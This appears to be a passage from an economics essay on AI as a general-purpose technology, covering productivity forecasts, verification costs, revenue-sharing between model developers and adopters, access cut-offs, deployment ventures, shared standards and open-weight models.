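Economists also disagree about how large the gains will eventually be. Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that AI would raise US total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the numbers they put into it:

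| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy made up of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gain is the product of the first four rows, so the tenfold difference comes from several assumptions multiplied together. Aghion and Bunel's first number is three times Acemoglu's, their second is about twice his, and their third is 1.5 times his. If Acemoglu had changed only the share of tasks that AI could affect, from 20% to 60%, his result would have been about 2%.

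In 2026 Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over the six years to 2030 under three scenarios. The highest estimate assumes that AI affects half of all tasks, that companies use it in 60% of cases and that it more than doubles productivity in those cases.

The numbers in the second and third rows depend on co-invention. Whether automating a task is profitable depends on the cost of reorganising work around the automation, and the saving depends on how well the company reorganises. Both numbers also depend on how good the models become, and so on how much developers invest. An economist who treats them as fixed is therefore assuming a particular level of coordination between developers and adopters.

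The formula also measures only savings on existing tasks. If someone had applied it to a steam-powered factory switching to electricity in 1900, it would have counted the small saving on power and missed the much larger gains from rearranging the factory. If deep learning has similar effects, or speeds up research, even the higher forecasts could be too low.

Haskel and Corrado, by contrast, include investment in data and other intangible assets. They estimate that AI will raise annual growth in output per hour by up to 1 percentage point in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Acemoglu's, because output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment.

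### The cost of checking

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies technology and work, doubts that AI will match even the short productivity boom that computers brought around 2000. His main reason, given in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), is what he calls a verification tax. A spreadsheet does arithmetic reliably and a search engine finds sources that exist, but a language model can produce something that looks right and is wrong. Somebody accountable for the result therefore has to check it, and that person needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

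Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, which filed an emergency court motion containing citations that an AI tool had made up. The opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did.

Frey thinks the gains will depend on how easily people can check the output. In a study of customer support, where the work was fairly standard, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. In an early 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced programmers about 19% slower on their own projects, though coding agents have since improved so much that this result is a poor guide to programming today. The general point doesn't depend on that trial, because checking a legal argument or a diagnosis is still harder than running a program's tests.

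Agents could make the problem better or worse. They make fewer mistakes than older models on many tasks, but an agent that wrongly moves money or deletes a database can do more damage than a chatbot that writes a bad paragraph. Frey also worries that companies will hire fewer junior staff and later find that nobody has the experience to check the AI's work.

Frey's remedy includes records of where claims come from and what an agent did, and clear standards for how carefully people must check. Companies, courts and insurers would have to develop these, which is also a form of co-invention, so his argument is partly about how long adopters will need. It implies permanently weak benefits only if checking remains expensive after this work is done.

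### Could AI agents do some of the co-invention?

Earlier general-purpose technologies couldn't help redesign the organisations that used them, as an electric motor couldn't plan a new factory. But an AI agent can already rewrite a company's old software, and rewriting software was a large part of the work of switching from mainframes.

Agents seem especially well suited to one of the problems that Bresnahan and Greenstein found. Sites were slow to remove their last mainframe if they depended on specialised programs from small software companies. These companies often had too few customers to justify rewriting the programs. If an agent can do the rewriting cheaply, a small market is much less of an obstacle. An agent could also test the new system against the old one, which might shorten the expensive period when a company has to run both.

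But software is usually the smaller part of the cost. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, companies that install large planning systems almost always spend several times more on redesigning their procedures and training people than on the hardware and software. Suppose a company would spend $1 million on the technology and $3 million on redesign and training. If agents cut the technology cost by 90%, the total falls by less than a quarter, from $4 million to $3.1 million. If they also halve the cost of redesign and training, the total falls to $1.6 million.

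How far agents can cut that second amount is uncertain. An agent could interview staff, find out where work gets held up, suggest a better procedure and write the training material. But it can't make the doctors and administrators in the emergency department want the same thing, and somebody still has to decide who is responsible when the new procedure goes wrong. A company may also never have written down much of what it needs to know about its own work.

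If agents turn out to be good at co-invention, better models will make it cheaper as well as more valuable. Adopters would then respond more strongly to each improvement, as they do when a technology is a method of inventing. They would also have another reason to wait, since next year's model might do the redesign for less.

### Adjustment time, weak benefits or a coordination failure?

The slow gains have three possible explanations. Adopters may be making worthwhile changes that take time to produce gains. AI may be worth less to most of them than its supporters believe. Or there may be changes that would benefit both developers and adopters but that neither finds worth starting alone.

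The right policy depends on why the gains are slow. If adopters only need time, governments and developers mostly don't need to intervene. If the benefits are weak, subsidies for adoption would waste money. Only a coordination failure would mean that a better arrangement between developers and adopters could create gains that the market is missing.

Each explanation leads to different predictions:

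| What to measure | Adjustment time | Weak benefits | Coordination failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adopters now spend on redesigning their work | A lot | Little | Little |
| Gains to early adopters after several years | Growing | Still small | Small, unless they work closely with a developer |
| Effect of an agreement between a developer and an adopter to share plans or data | Small | Small | Large |

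Spending on redesign is the most useful thing to measure first, because the J-curve requires companies to invest heavily during the dip. A company that had moved a tenth of its staff onto redesigning its work would probably notice a fall in sales per employee, as in the numerical example. Yet nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect in either direction, and using AI is optional for most tasks. This suggests that most companies haven't yet invested much in redesign, which makes it harder to explain the slow gains by adjustment time alone.

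The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that had put 1% of its staff on reorganisation and training for AI might not notice the difference or might not connect it with AI. Companies could settle the question by recording the hours their staff spend on this work. Statistical agencies could ask about those hours in the surveys that now ask whether a business uses AI.

Low spending could reflect either weak benefits or a coordination failure. To tell which, researchers need to know what happens when a developer and an adopter agree to plan together. Comparing hospitals that have such agreements with hospitals that don't would be misleading, since developers probably choose the partners with the most to gain. A fairer test would take hospitals that all want an agreement and give one to a random half. If those hospitals redesigned more of their work than the others did, and the combined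 gains to them and the developer exceeded the cost, a coordination failure would have been holding the others back. If the agreements made no difference, weak benefits would be the more likely explanation, although the hospitals might also need something the developer can't supply, such as a change in the rules on patient data.

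## Where do the interests of AI developers and adopters conflict?

A developer and a hospital planning a diagnostic model together would both want it to succeed, but each would want more of the money it earned. How they divided that money would also affect how much each was willing to invest. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) uses game theory to analyse such agreements.

### Agreeing on the split before the work begins

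In the game, a developer makes a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it to one field. The specialist could be an application builder or a hospital with its own software team. There are three steps:

1. The two sides agree on the share of revenue, $\delta$, that the developer will receive.
2. The developer pays to bring the technology to performance level $\alpha_0$.
3. The specialist decides whether to pay to raise performance further, to $\alpha_1$.

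In the simplest version, revenue equals the final performance level. Laufer and colleagues give an example in which the developer gets 80% of revenue and the specialist 20%. The developer brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25, so revenue is 25. The developer receives 20 and the specialist 5, and each pays its own costs.

Even a developer with all the bargaining power may want to share. Suppose its cost is $c_0\alpha_0^2$ and the specialist's cost is $c_1(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2$. Each side invests until a further improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, which gives

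$$\alpha_0 = \frac{\delta}{2c_0}, \qquad \alpha_1 - \alpha_0 = \frac{1-\delta}{2c_1}$$

If $c_1$ is half of $c_0$, the developer earns most by keeping two thirds of the revenue, because a larger share would discourage the specialist too much. If $c_1$ is at least as high as $c_0$, the developer would rather keep all the revenue.

This arrangement protects the specialist better than arm's-length trade does. A developer that posts a price can raise it after customers have rebuilt their work around the model, but here the specialist knows its share before spending anything. The developer also benefits from every invention that raises the specialist's revenue. If the developer charged per request instead, it would earn nothing extra when a law firm found a way to win more clients with the same number of requests.

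But the agreement covers only the split, so each side still keeps only part of the value it adds. The size of the resulting loss can be estimated with a calculation that isn't in the paper. With $c_0$ at about 0.019 and $c_1$ at 0.025, the formulas reproduce the 80/20 example, and the two sides together earn 16.2 after costs. The best split would give the developer 57% and raise their joint profit to 17.4. If they invested as a single company, they would earn 23.1, so the best split closes less than a fifth of the gap between the 80/20 split and a single company.

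These formulas also leave out innovational complementarity. The specialist's improvement depends on its own share and costs but not on $\alpha_0$, so a better general model doesn't lead the specialist to improve it more. Laufer and colleagues relax this assumption elsewhere, but the worked case explains how the two sides divide the gains better than it explains how they encourage each other to invent.

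Specialists can respond to a deal by contributing (improving the model for their field), free-riding (selling it as it is) or abstaining. Which they choose depends on two questions:

| Would the specialist at least cover its costs without improving the model? | Would a small improvement more than pay for itself? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes |
| Yes | No | Free-rides |
| No | Yes | Contributes if some larger investment would be profitable, otherwise abstains |
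| No | No | Abstains |

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model and changes nothing else is a free-rider, even though it pays for the model, because it contributes no inventions of its own. For a model of given quality, the larger the developer's share of the gains, the less likely a customer is to adopt the model or to invent something to go with it. A developer that demands more may therefore keep a customer who no longer invents.

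### Who will keep the gains?

How developers and adopters split the gains depends on bargaining power, and researchers disagree about who will have it. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expected a few large companies to dominate foundation models. They start from David Teece's 1986 argument that an innovator's profits depend on whether rivals can copy the innovation and on who controls the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to turn the innovation into a product customers will buy.

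Azoulay and colleagues don't think secrecy will keep rivals out for long. In March 2023, a week after Meta began accepting requests for access to its Llama model, the weights leaked online. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or models derived directly from it. Yet customers continued to adopt proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

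They attribute this to assets that the leaders control and nobody can copy from a file: computing facilities, systems for serving a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback that improves the model. Newcomers would mostly have to build applications on the leaders' models, much as app makers depend on Apple and Google.

Narayanan and Kapur (2026), in *Up the Stack*, expect competition to push the price of using a model down towards the cost of serving each request, because the leading models perform similarly, cost similar amounts to make and are easy to switch between. Suppose two developers sell identical models for three cents a request, and serving a request costs one cent. Either can take the other's customers by charging 2.9 cents, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to one cent, which leaves almost nothing to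 pay for training. Tsoy gets a similar result when nothing limits price competition: providers compete until they earn nothing from their customers and leave the market.

Narayanan and Kapur also cite the history of airlines and enterprise software. Airlines have been very useful to other businesses, but their net margins are typically 2 to 4%. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI developers to move "up the stack" into applications such as coding agents, assistants with access to a company's documents, and agents that work as part of a team. Once an assistant holds a company's records and runs its procedures, replacing it is expensive, so the developer can charge more.

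If Azoulay and colleagues are right, developers can profit from better models, but adopters pay high markups and have reason to fear worse terms later, which could weaken their incentive to innovate. Developers might also become complacent. Research on competition suggests that innovation is greatest when competition is moderate, because firms with too few rivals feel no urgency and firms with too many don't earn enough to pay for research.

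If Narayanan and Kapur are right, cheap models will give adopters nearly the right incentive to invest, but developers will have little reason to improve a model they can sell only at cost. Developers regain a reward for improving the model if they move into applications. But adopters who expect to be locked in may then invest less, or spend money on keeping their systems portable instead of improving them.

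In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, an application builder can become locked in to a model through its own work, even without a restrictive contract. As the builder adapts the model and collects feedback from users, it learns how the model behaves, which makes further adaptation easier. The more it invests, the more it gives up by switching. In the paper's economic model, a builder that considers only the current period makes an effort proportional to the share of revenue it keeps. Raising the developer's fee from 20% to 40% of the builder's revenue would cut that share from 80% to 60%, and so cut effort by a quarter.

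### What the market looks like so far

So far, the evidence doesn't fully support either account. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years. A model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months. This is more competition than Azoulay and colleagues expected, although the OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the risks to competition to grow.

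The OECD also finds that language model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers still earn margins because their costs have fallen too. Zhang and colleagues report a median gross margin of 73% on the OpenRouter marketplace. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that total demand isn't very sensitive to price and concludes that language models are "not yet a commodity". Many customers pay more for a model that is better or more reliable.

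Narayanan and Kapur accept that today's market differs from the one they predict. They expect margins to collapse only when large training runs stop producing much better models, so current prices can't show whether they are right. Their prediction that developers will move into applications already has better support.

### When a supplier is also a competitor

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a developer always welcomes an adopter's invention because it increases sales of the technology, but a developer that also sells its own applications may not welcome inventions that compete with them. For example, Anthropic sells access to its Claude models as well as Claude Code, which competes with coding tools that other companies build on Claude. When a rival tool improves, Anthropic earns more from access but may lose Claude Code customers.

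*The Inference Bottleneck* examines when a developer in this position gains by giving rival builders slower or more limited service than its own application gets. Worse service drives some of the rivals' customers to the developer's application, but it also drives away builders who pay for access. The developer discriminates when the first effect earns it more than the second one costs:

$$\alpha\, m\, S\,(1 - S + s) \;>\; \frac{\eta\, p\, \rho}{q}$$

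The left side is the gain from winning customers. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model ($\alpha$), the developer's margin on its own application ($m$), and the market shares of that application ($S$) and of each rival ($s$). The right side is the access revenue the developer loses. It depends on the access price ($p$), the chance that a rival builder uses the developer's model ($\rho$), how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service ($\eta$), and the quality that rivals now receive ($q$). The developer has more reason to discriminate when its own application is profitable, and less when access fees are high or builders can easily leave.

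Because the developer's and builders' investments complement each other, worse service from the developer also leads rival builders to invest less. This would normally hurt the developer, but here it helps the developer's own application. The result comes from a simplified market with a single developer, so it shows that the motive can exist but not how common it is.

A few disputes have been documented. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler argue for rules against such conduct, but the co-founder's own explanation leaves little doubt that the motive was commercial.

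In 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought. Reuters' *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Commercial rivalry may also have played a part, since SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the competing Grok models, and Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion.

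In both disputes, the developer acted when a rival developer had bought the builder or seemed likely to, so the disputes don't show that developers cut off independent builders for being too successful. But many start-ups hope that a larger company will buy them, and a start-up is worth less to a buyer if its main supplier might withdraw after the sale.

AI developers that compete with their customers seem more often to keep selling to them than to cut them off. The design company Canva had to compete with an Anthropic application while buying Anthropic's models, according to Long (龙) in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information in August 2026. Some investors had warned application builders that Anthropic might reserve its best technology for its own products.

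Developers can have other reasons to restrict access. Long reports that the US government pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some models in stages, with approval for each customer, because it feared criminal misuse. Both companies also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic also deliberately weakened its Fable model at cybersecurity tasks, though developers don't have to accept such limits in their own applications.

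*The Inference Bottleneck* discusses a similar case from April 2026, when Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected partners. An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer is restricting a model to prevent harm or to protect its own products. Either way, a builder without access can't invent anything that needs the better model.

The risk that a supplier will cut off access can stop a product from being built, even if cut-offs are rare. Suppose a product costs 100 to build and will earn 130, but there is a one-in-four chance that the supplier withdraws and the builder earns nothing. The expected return is 97.5, less than the cost, so the builder doesn't go ahead.

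### How easily can builders switch?

Defenders of the industry's partnerships see an efficient division of labour, in which large technology companies supply money and computing power while smaller developers and application builders supply ideas. Most of the agreements aren't exclusive, so a company that gets poor terms from one partner can go to another.

There is good evidence that many builders have alternatives. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Cursor already let its users choose among many companies' models, so it could lose access to OpenAI's models and still have a product. A builder that can switch developers is also safer from discrimination, since a developer that drives it away loses revenue.

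But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its customers aren't typical. Kim's study of retired models found that switching takes far more work for an application built on a fine-tuned model. Fradkin also concludes that models differ enough for developers to keep some power over prices.

Switching AI suppliers is probably harder for the final adopter than for the application builder. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that lock-in and the exclusion of rivals are most likely in applications, especially on mobile phones, rather than in chips or cloud computing. A builder can send its requests to another model, but a hospital that relies on a developer's own assistant would have to move its records and procedures and retrain its staff. If developers continue to move into applications, the current ease of switching between models will protect adopters less.

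Some builders are training their own models to depend less on the developers who supply them. Long gives Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey as examples. This gives builders more bargaining power, and a model trained for legal work may itself be an invention. But if a builder trains a model mainly in case its supplier stops supplying it, it duplicates work the developer has already done.

### Do enormous investments refute the theory?

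According to the OECD, the five largest US technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026. Narayanan and Kapur cite projections of $4–8 trillion for AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. The industry does not seem to be investing too little, which is the most serious objection to applying Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory to AI.

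One possible reply is that the theory concerns research that improves the technology, while much of this money pays for buildings and chips. A data centre that serves requests for an existing model adds capacity without improving the model. This is only a partial answer, because developers also need data centres to train better models, which is expensive too.

Rivalry among AI developers can lead to high spending but slow progress. A developer may spend heavily to take customers from its competitors, and several developers may pay separately for nearly the same advance. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion and reach the same quality, while a planner would spend $20 billion on a single, better model. The market would spend 50% more than the planner and end up with a worse model. Some duplication is useful, however, when nobody knows which approach will work.

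Developers may also be investing because they expect large profits later. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that with a net margin of 5%, the industry would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover an investment of $4–8 trillion over five years. The upper revenue figure is about a quarter of the world's current annual output. They conclude that the investment makes economic sense only if developers expect to lock customers in. If so, the expected profits largely solve the developers' problem of getting paid for their research. But those profits would come from adopters, who would keep less of the value of their own inventions and so have less reason to invest.

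The shortfall could therefore be mostly on the adopters' side. The earlier numerical example has two application sectors and a developer that takes half of the value. Suppose rivalry or the hope of future profit leads that developer to raise the quality of the technology, $z$, from 0.067 to the planner's level of 0.333.

| | Market outcome | Developer invests at the planner's level | Planner's optimum |
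|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the technology, $z$ | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Adopters' technology, $T$ | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Total surplus | 0.418 | 0.444 | 0.667 |

The quality of the technology rises fivefold, but adopters still reach only half the level the planner would choose, because they keep only half of what they create. Total surplus hardly improves. As long as adopters respond this weakly, the best level of $z$ would be about 0.23, so a developer that raised it to 0.333 would invest too much. An industry can therefore invest too much in models while investing too little in their use.

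This seems a plausible description of AI today. Spending on models and data centres is very high, while the survey by Yotzov and colleagues suggests that few companies have reorganised much. The OECD warns that companies may be slow to invest in the data, skills and organisational change that large productivity gains require. But adopters may be investing little because AI isn't worth much to them yet, in which case there is no shortfall to correct.

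The estimate by Zhang and colleagues points to modest underinvestment by developers, even without counting the inventions that a better model would prompt. Developers' heavy spending is good evidence against a large shortfall in their own investment, but it is no evidence about whether adopters invest enough.

### Which customers shape the models?

In AI, the horizontal externality seems to come mainly from demand for software. Programming accounts for about half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, and several leading developers sell their own coding agents.

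The tests researchers use to improve AI agents have a similar focus. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of these tasks to occupations in a US government database, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of the matches they reviewed. Most of the tasks involved computing and mathematics, which employ only 7.6% of American workers.

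Other fields got very little attention, even where people do most of their work on computers:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers. They mostly left out the skill of dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues think researchers choose what is convenient to test. A programming task is easy to describe and a computer can check the answer, whereas it may take months to tell whether a manager's decision was right.

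Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of what developers work on, because many come from universities and developers also have private tests that outsiders can't see. The study also doesn't show who pays for model improvements. But the study and the data on use together suggest that software gets attention both because its customers pay and because progress is easy to measure.

Other sectors benefit to some extent from programmers' spending on AI without paying for the research themselves, which is the externality that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. An agent that writes good software can automate a spreadsheet for an accountant or analyse data for a hospital. Wang and colleagues accept that progress in software may speed up other work, but argue that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to each field. A lawyer needs a model that can identify which precedents still apply,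 and improving its programming may do little to help with that.

Language creates a similar divide. The OECD reports that models perform significantly worse in other languages than in English, and most don't support many of the world's languages at all. A small country's hospitals may have many uses for a medical model, but their combined spending may be too small to influence what a developer in California works on.

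It makes sense for developers to start where progress is cheapest, even if their focus is uneven as a result. The uneven focus becomes a failure when an improvement would be worth more than it costs but nobody has enough reason to pay for it. Suppose a good set of legal test cases would cost 50 to produce, and the resulting improvement in models would be worth 2 to each of 100 law firms. The total gain would be 200, but no firm would spend 50 to gain 2. A developer could pay for the test cases, but only if it expected to capture at least a quarter of the gain. It would then have a reason to keep them private so that its rivals couldn't use them.

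## Which arrangements could coordinate developers and adopters?

In theory, the simplest remedy is a contract. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suppose that a developer and one application sector sign a binding agreement on how far to develop the general-purpose technology, $z$, and the sector's own technology, $T_a$. They choose both levels to maximise their combined payoff, $\pi_a + \pi_g$, so each takes account of what its work is worth to the other. Technology then improves in every sector, and the sectors outside the agreement also earn more. The number of sectors using the general-purpose technology can grow but not shrink.

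Two application sectors could also sign a contract with each other. The earlier numerical example, in which the developer takes half of the value from two adopters, shows how much each kind of contract might achieve:

| Who signs | Quality of the technology, $z$ | Adopters' technology, $T$ | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.418 |
| The two adopters | 0.071 | 0.286 | 0.439 |
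| The developer and one adopter | 0.185 | 0.593 for the partner, 0.296 for the other | 0.546 |
| Everyone (planner's optimum) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

(In the second row, the adopters commit themselves before the developer chooses $z$, because otherwise it couldn't respond to their agreement.)

A contract between the developer and one adopter closes about half of the gap to the optimum. A contract between adopters closes much less of it, because each adopter still gives half of its value to the developer.

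The example also shows why such contracts are rare. If the partner still paid the developer half of its value, the partner would earn nothing at $T = 0.593$, so the developer would have to pay the partner to take part. Once the developer had delivered the better technology, the partner would earn more by breaking its promise and cutting $T$ to 0.296. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the need for a binding contract "a big 'if'". They add that neither side can forecast technology well enough to specify much in advance.

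They also point out that each sector would rather let others make the contracts. In the example, the payoff of the adopter outside the contract rises from 0.071 to 0.088 with no effort. The adopter in the contract would rather sign than wait for the other adopter to sign only if it received at least 15% of the pair's joint gain.

### Developers' engineers inside the customer

In 2026, AI developers began placing their own engineers with customers on a large scale, a looser way of planning together. In May, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion of investment and 19 partners, including investment firms and consultancies. The new company first agreed to buy a firm with about 150 engineers and specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that a second purchase would bring the number of engineers into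 the hundreds.

Anthropic formed a similar company, now called Ode, with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a $1.5 billion venture with about 160 engineers. Amazon's cloud division has announced a $1 billion unit of its own, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*

A typical OpenAI project begins with a study of where AI would be most useful to the customer. The engineers then work with the customer's staff to redesign a few procedures and connect the models to the customer's data and tools. This addresses the vertical externality, because the developer takes on part of the co-invention. OpenAI also promises that its engineers can build for capabilities its models don't have yet, which would give customers the foresight that a posted price can't. Information could also flow from customers to developers,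 since Ode works directly with Anthropic's research and product staff (Quartz, 2026). These plans come from launch announcements and are not yet evidence that either side invents more.

Some evidence comes from the Spanish bank BBVA, whose staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer suggested a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Zhao (赵) in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, an article based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

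BBVA's case is consistent with a coordination failure, since the bank was already investing and lacked only knowledge that OpenAI had. But BBVA is also a founding partner of the deployment company, and one success is weak evidence about the average project. The engineer's advice was about how to use existing models, and an independent consultant could have learned that too.

The main drawback is that these teams can serve few customers. Zhao reports that a team has one to five engineers and stays for months or years. If OpenAI had 500 engineers working in teams of three, it could serve about 170 customers at a time, while more than a million businesses use its products. Most adopters will therefore benefit only if the lessons these teams learn spread beyond the customers they serve.

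Private equity firms, which buy companies to improve and resell them, could help coordinate developers and adopters. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A fund that owns 50 companies has a reason to pay for a tool once and use it in all of them, so it considers the benefits to other companies that 50 separate owners would ignore. This reduces the horizontal externality, at least among companies with the same owner.

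Consultancies also carry lessons from one client to the next. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says that partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC lead this work for the largest enterprises, while the new firm will serve mid-sized ones that lack the staff, such as community banks and regional health systems. But Lichtenberg's *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (2026) notes that the new firm also competes directly with the large consultancies. A consultancy that expects a developer to compete for its clients has a reason to keep what it learns to itself.

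### Who pays, and for what?

Joint projects also need a way to divide the gains. Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee and own the resulting software, and fewer than 10% pay bonuses linked to results, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French news summary. One client, the risk-management software company LogicGate, paid a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent and sells it to other companies.

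A fixed fee gives the client the right incentive because the client keeps the full value of anything it adds later. LogicGate also earns something from the benefit to other adopters. But the engineers gain little from making the software better than the contract requires, apart from a better reputation and any extra use of the developer's models.

A fee linked to results would reward the engineers for better work, but clients may not want one. *The billable hour has a Claude Code problem* (Neely, 2026) gives an example from an interview with Eddie Siegel, Ode's chief technology officer. A client was paying about a dollar to process each document, and Ode expected to cut this to about eight cents. Ode proposed a flat fee plus a share of any savings below 20 cents. Even if Ode had taken all of those savings, the client would have kept 80 of the 92 cents saved per document, before paying the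 flat fee. The client refused because it believed Ode would succeed and wanted to keep all the savings.

Siegel also said that building can take months before anyone can measure results, and that some customers hardly use what they get. Low use is a particular problem for a results-based fee, because the engineers' pay then depends on work that only the customer can do. In November 2026, the AI companies and their private equity partners were still working out how to charge, according to The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

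### Putting both sides in one company

If a developer owns an application builder, neither has to enforce a contract against the other. The merged company maximises the two sides' combined payoff, as in the third row of the table. Developers have combined the two roles by making their own coding agents and by buying application builders. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that OpenAI has acquired application companies in coding, personal finance and health technology.

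The outside adopter in the table gains because it doesn't compete with the developer's partner. A rival of the merged company might get slower or more limited service. Partnerships short of a merger can also have this effect. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve an AI developer that was its partner.

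A developer also can't coordinate with most adopters by buying them. It can buy a coding start-up, but buying one bank or hospital would give it little expertise in banking or surgery, and it still wouldn't own the others.

A dominant company can coordinate others without owning them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe how IBM in computing and AT&T in telecommunications shaped their own technology and encouraged complementary inventions. When competition increased, both markets lost "the obvious enforcer of implicit technology contracts". More competition can therefore lower prices while making coordination harder. In AI, Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic received 40% of spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The market is concentrated, but no single company can set the direction for everyone.

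### Shared standards

Once no company dominates, firms turn to weaker methods of coordination. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg list alliances, consortia, formal standards, software "missionaries" and the systematic manipulation of the trade press. Firms use all of these to show others where a technology is heading and encourage them to build for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought these methods probably left most of the externalities in place.

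The best-known standard in AI is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 and which OpenAI and Google also support. It gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data. Connecting 10 AI applications to 50 business systems could take 500 separate connectors without a standard, but only 60 implementations of a shared protocol, one for each application and system.

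A standard like this mainly helps adopters. A hospital that connects its records through a common protocol can keep the connection when it changes models, so it risks less by investing early. The standard also reduces the horizontal externality, because many other adopters can use a connector that one adopter pays for.

But the protocol doesn't fund better models or help anyone predict what the next model will do. It may weaken developers' incentives a little, since customers who can leave easily are less profitable. Adopters still have to test how a new model behaves with their tools, because a standard connection doesn't make two models behave the same way. And if a standard spreads early, its design mistakes can become hard to fix.

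### Open weights, if somebody pays

Open weights go further, because an adopter that runs its own copy of a model pays no markup and doesn't have to fear that the developer will withdraw it. In the numerical example, letting adopters keep all of their value raises total surplus from 0.418 to 0.500 even if the technology never improves.

Suppose an outside sponsor also paid for the research, spending 0.222 to bring $z$ to 0.333, and gave the technology away. Adopters would choose $T = 0.667$, and the market would reach the planner's optimum. The two-sided appropriability problem would disappear because the sponsor wouldn't recover its costs from adopters.

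Such a sponsor is hard to find. Companies that have released open-weight models include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta earns its money from advertising and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so both can benefit from cheap models without charging for them. But such a company will pay only for improvements that help its main business, and it can stop when its strategy changes. Openness also has limits. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta requires the heaviest users of its Llama models to sign licence agreements, whose terms could in principle differ between customers.

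Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, so American adopters that use their models also face a political risk. If the United States restricted these models, adopters would lose part of what they had built around them. They could switch to another open model, but it would need a sponsor too.

### Large early buyers

A customer with demanding needs and a large budget can pay for improvements that everyone else later uses. People often say that the US Defense Department "built" much of the American electronics industry in the 1950s and 1960s. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg find this plausible. The department was willing to pay for components far beyond what manufacturers could then make, and it took on part of the risk by assuring them it would buy the results.

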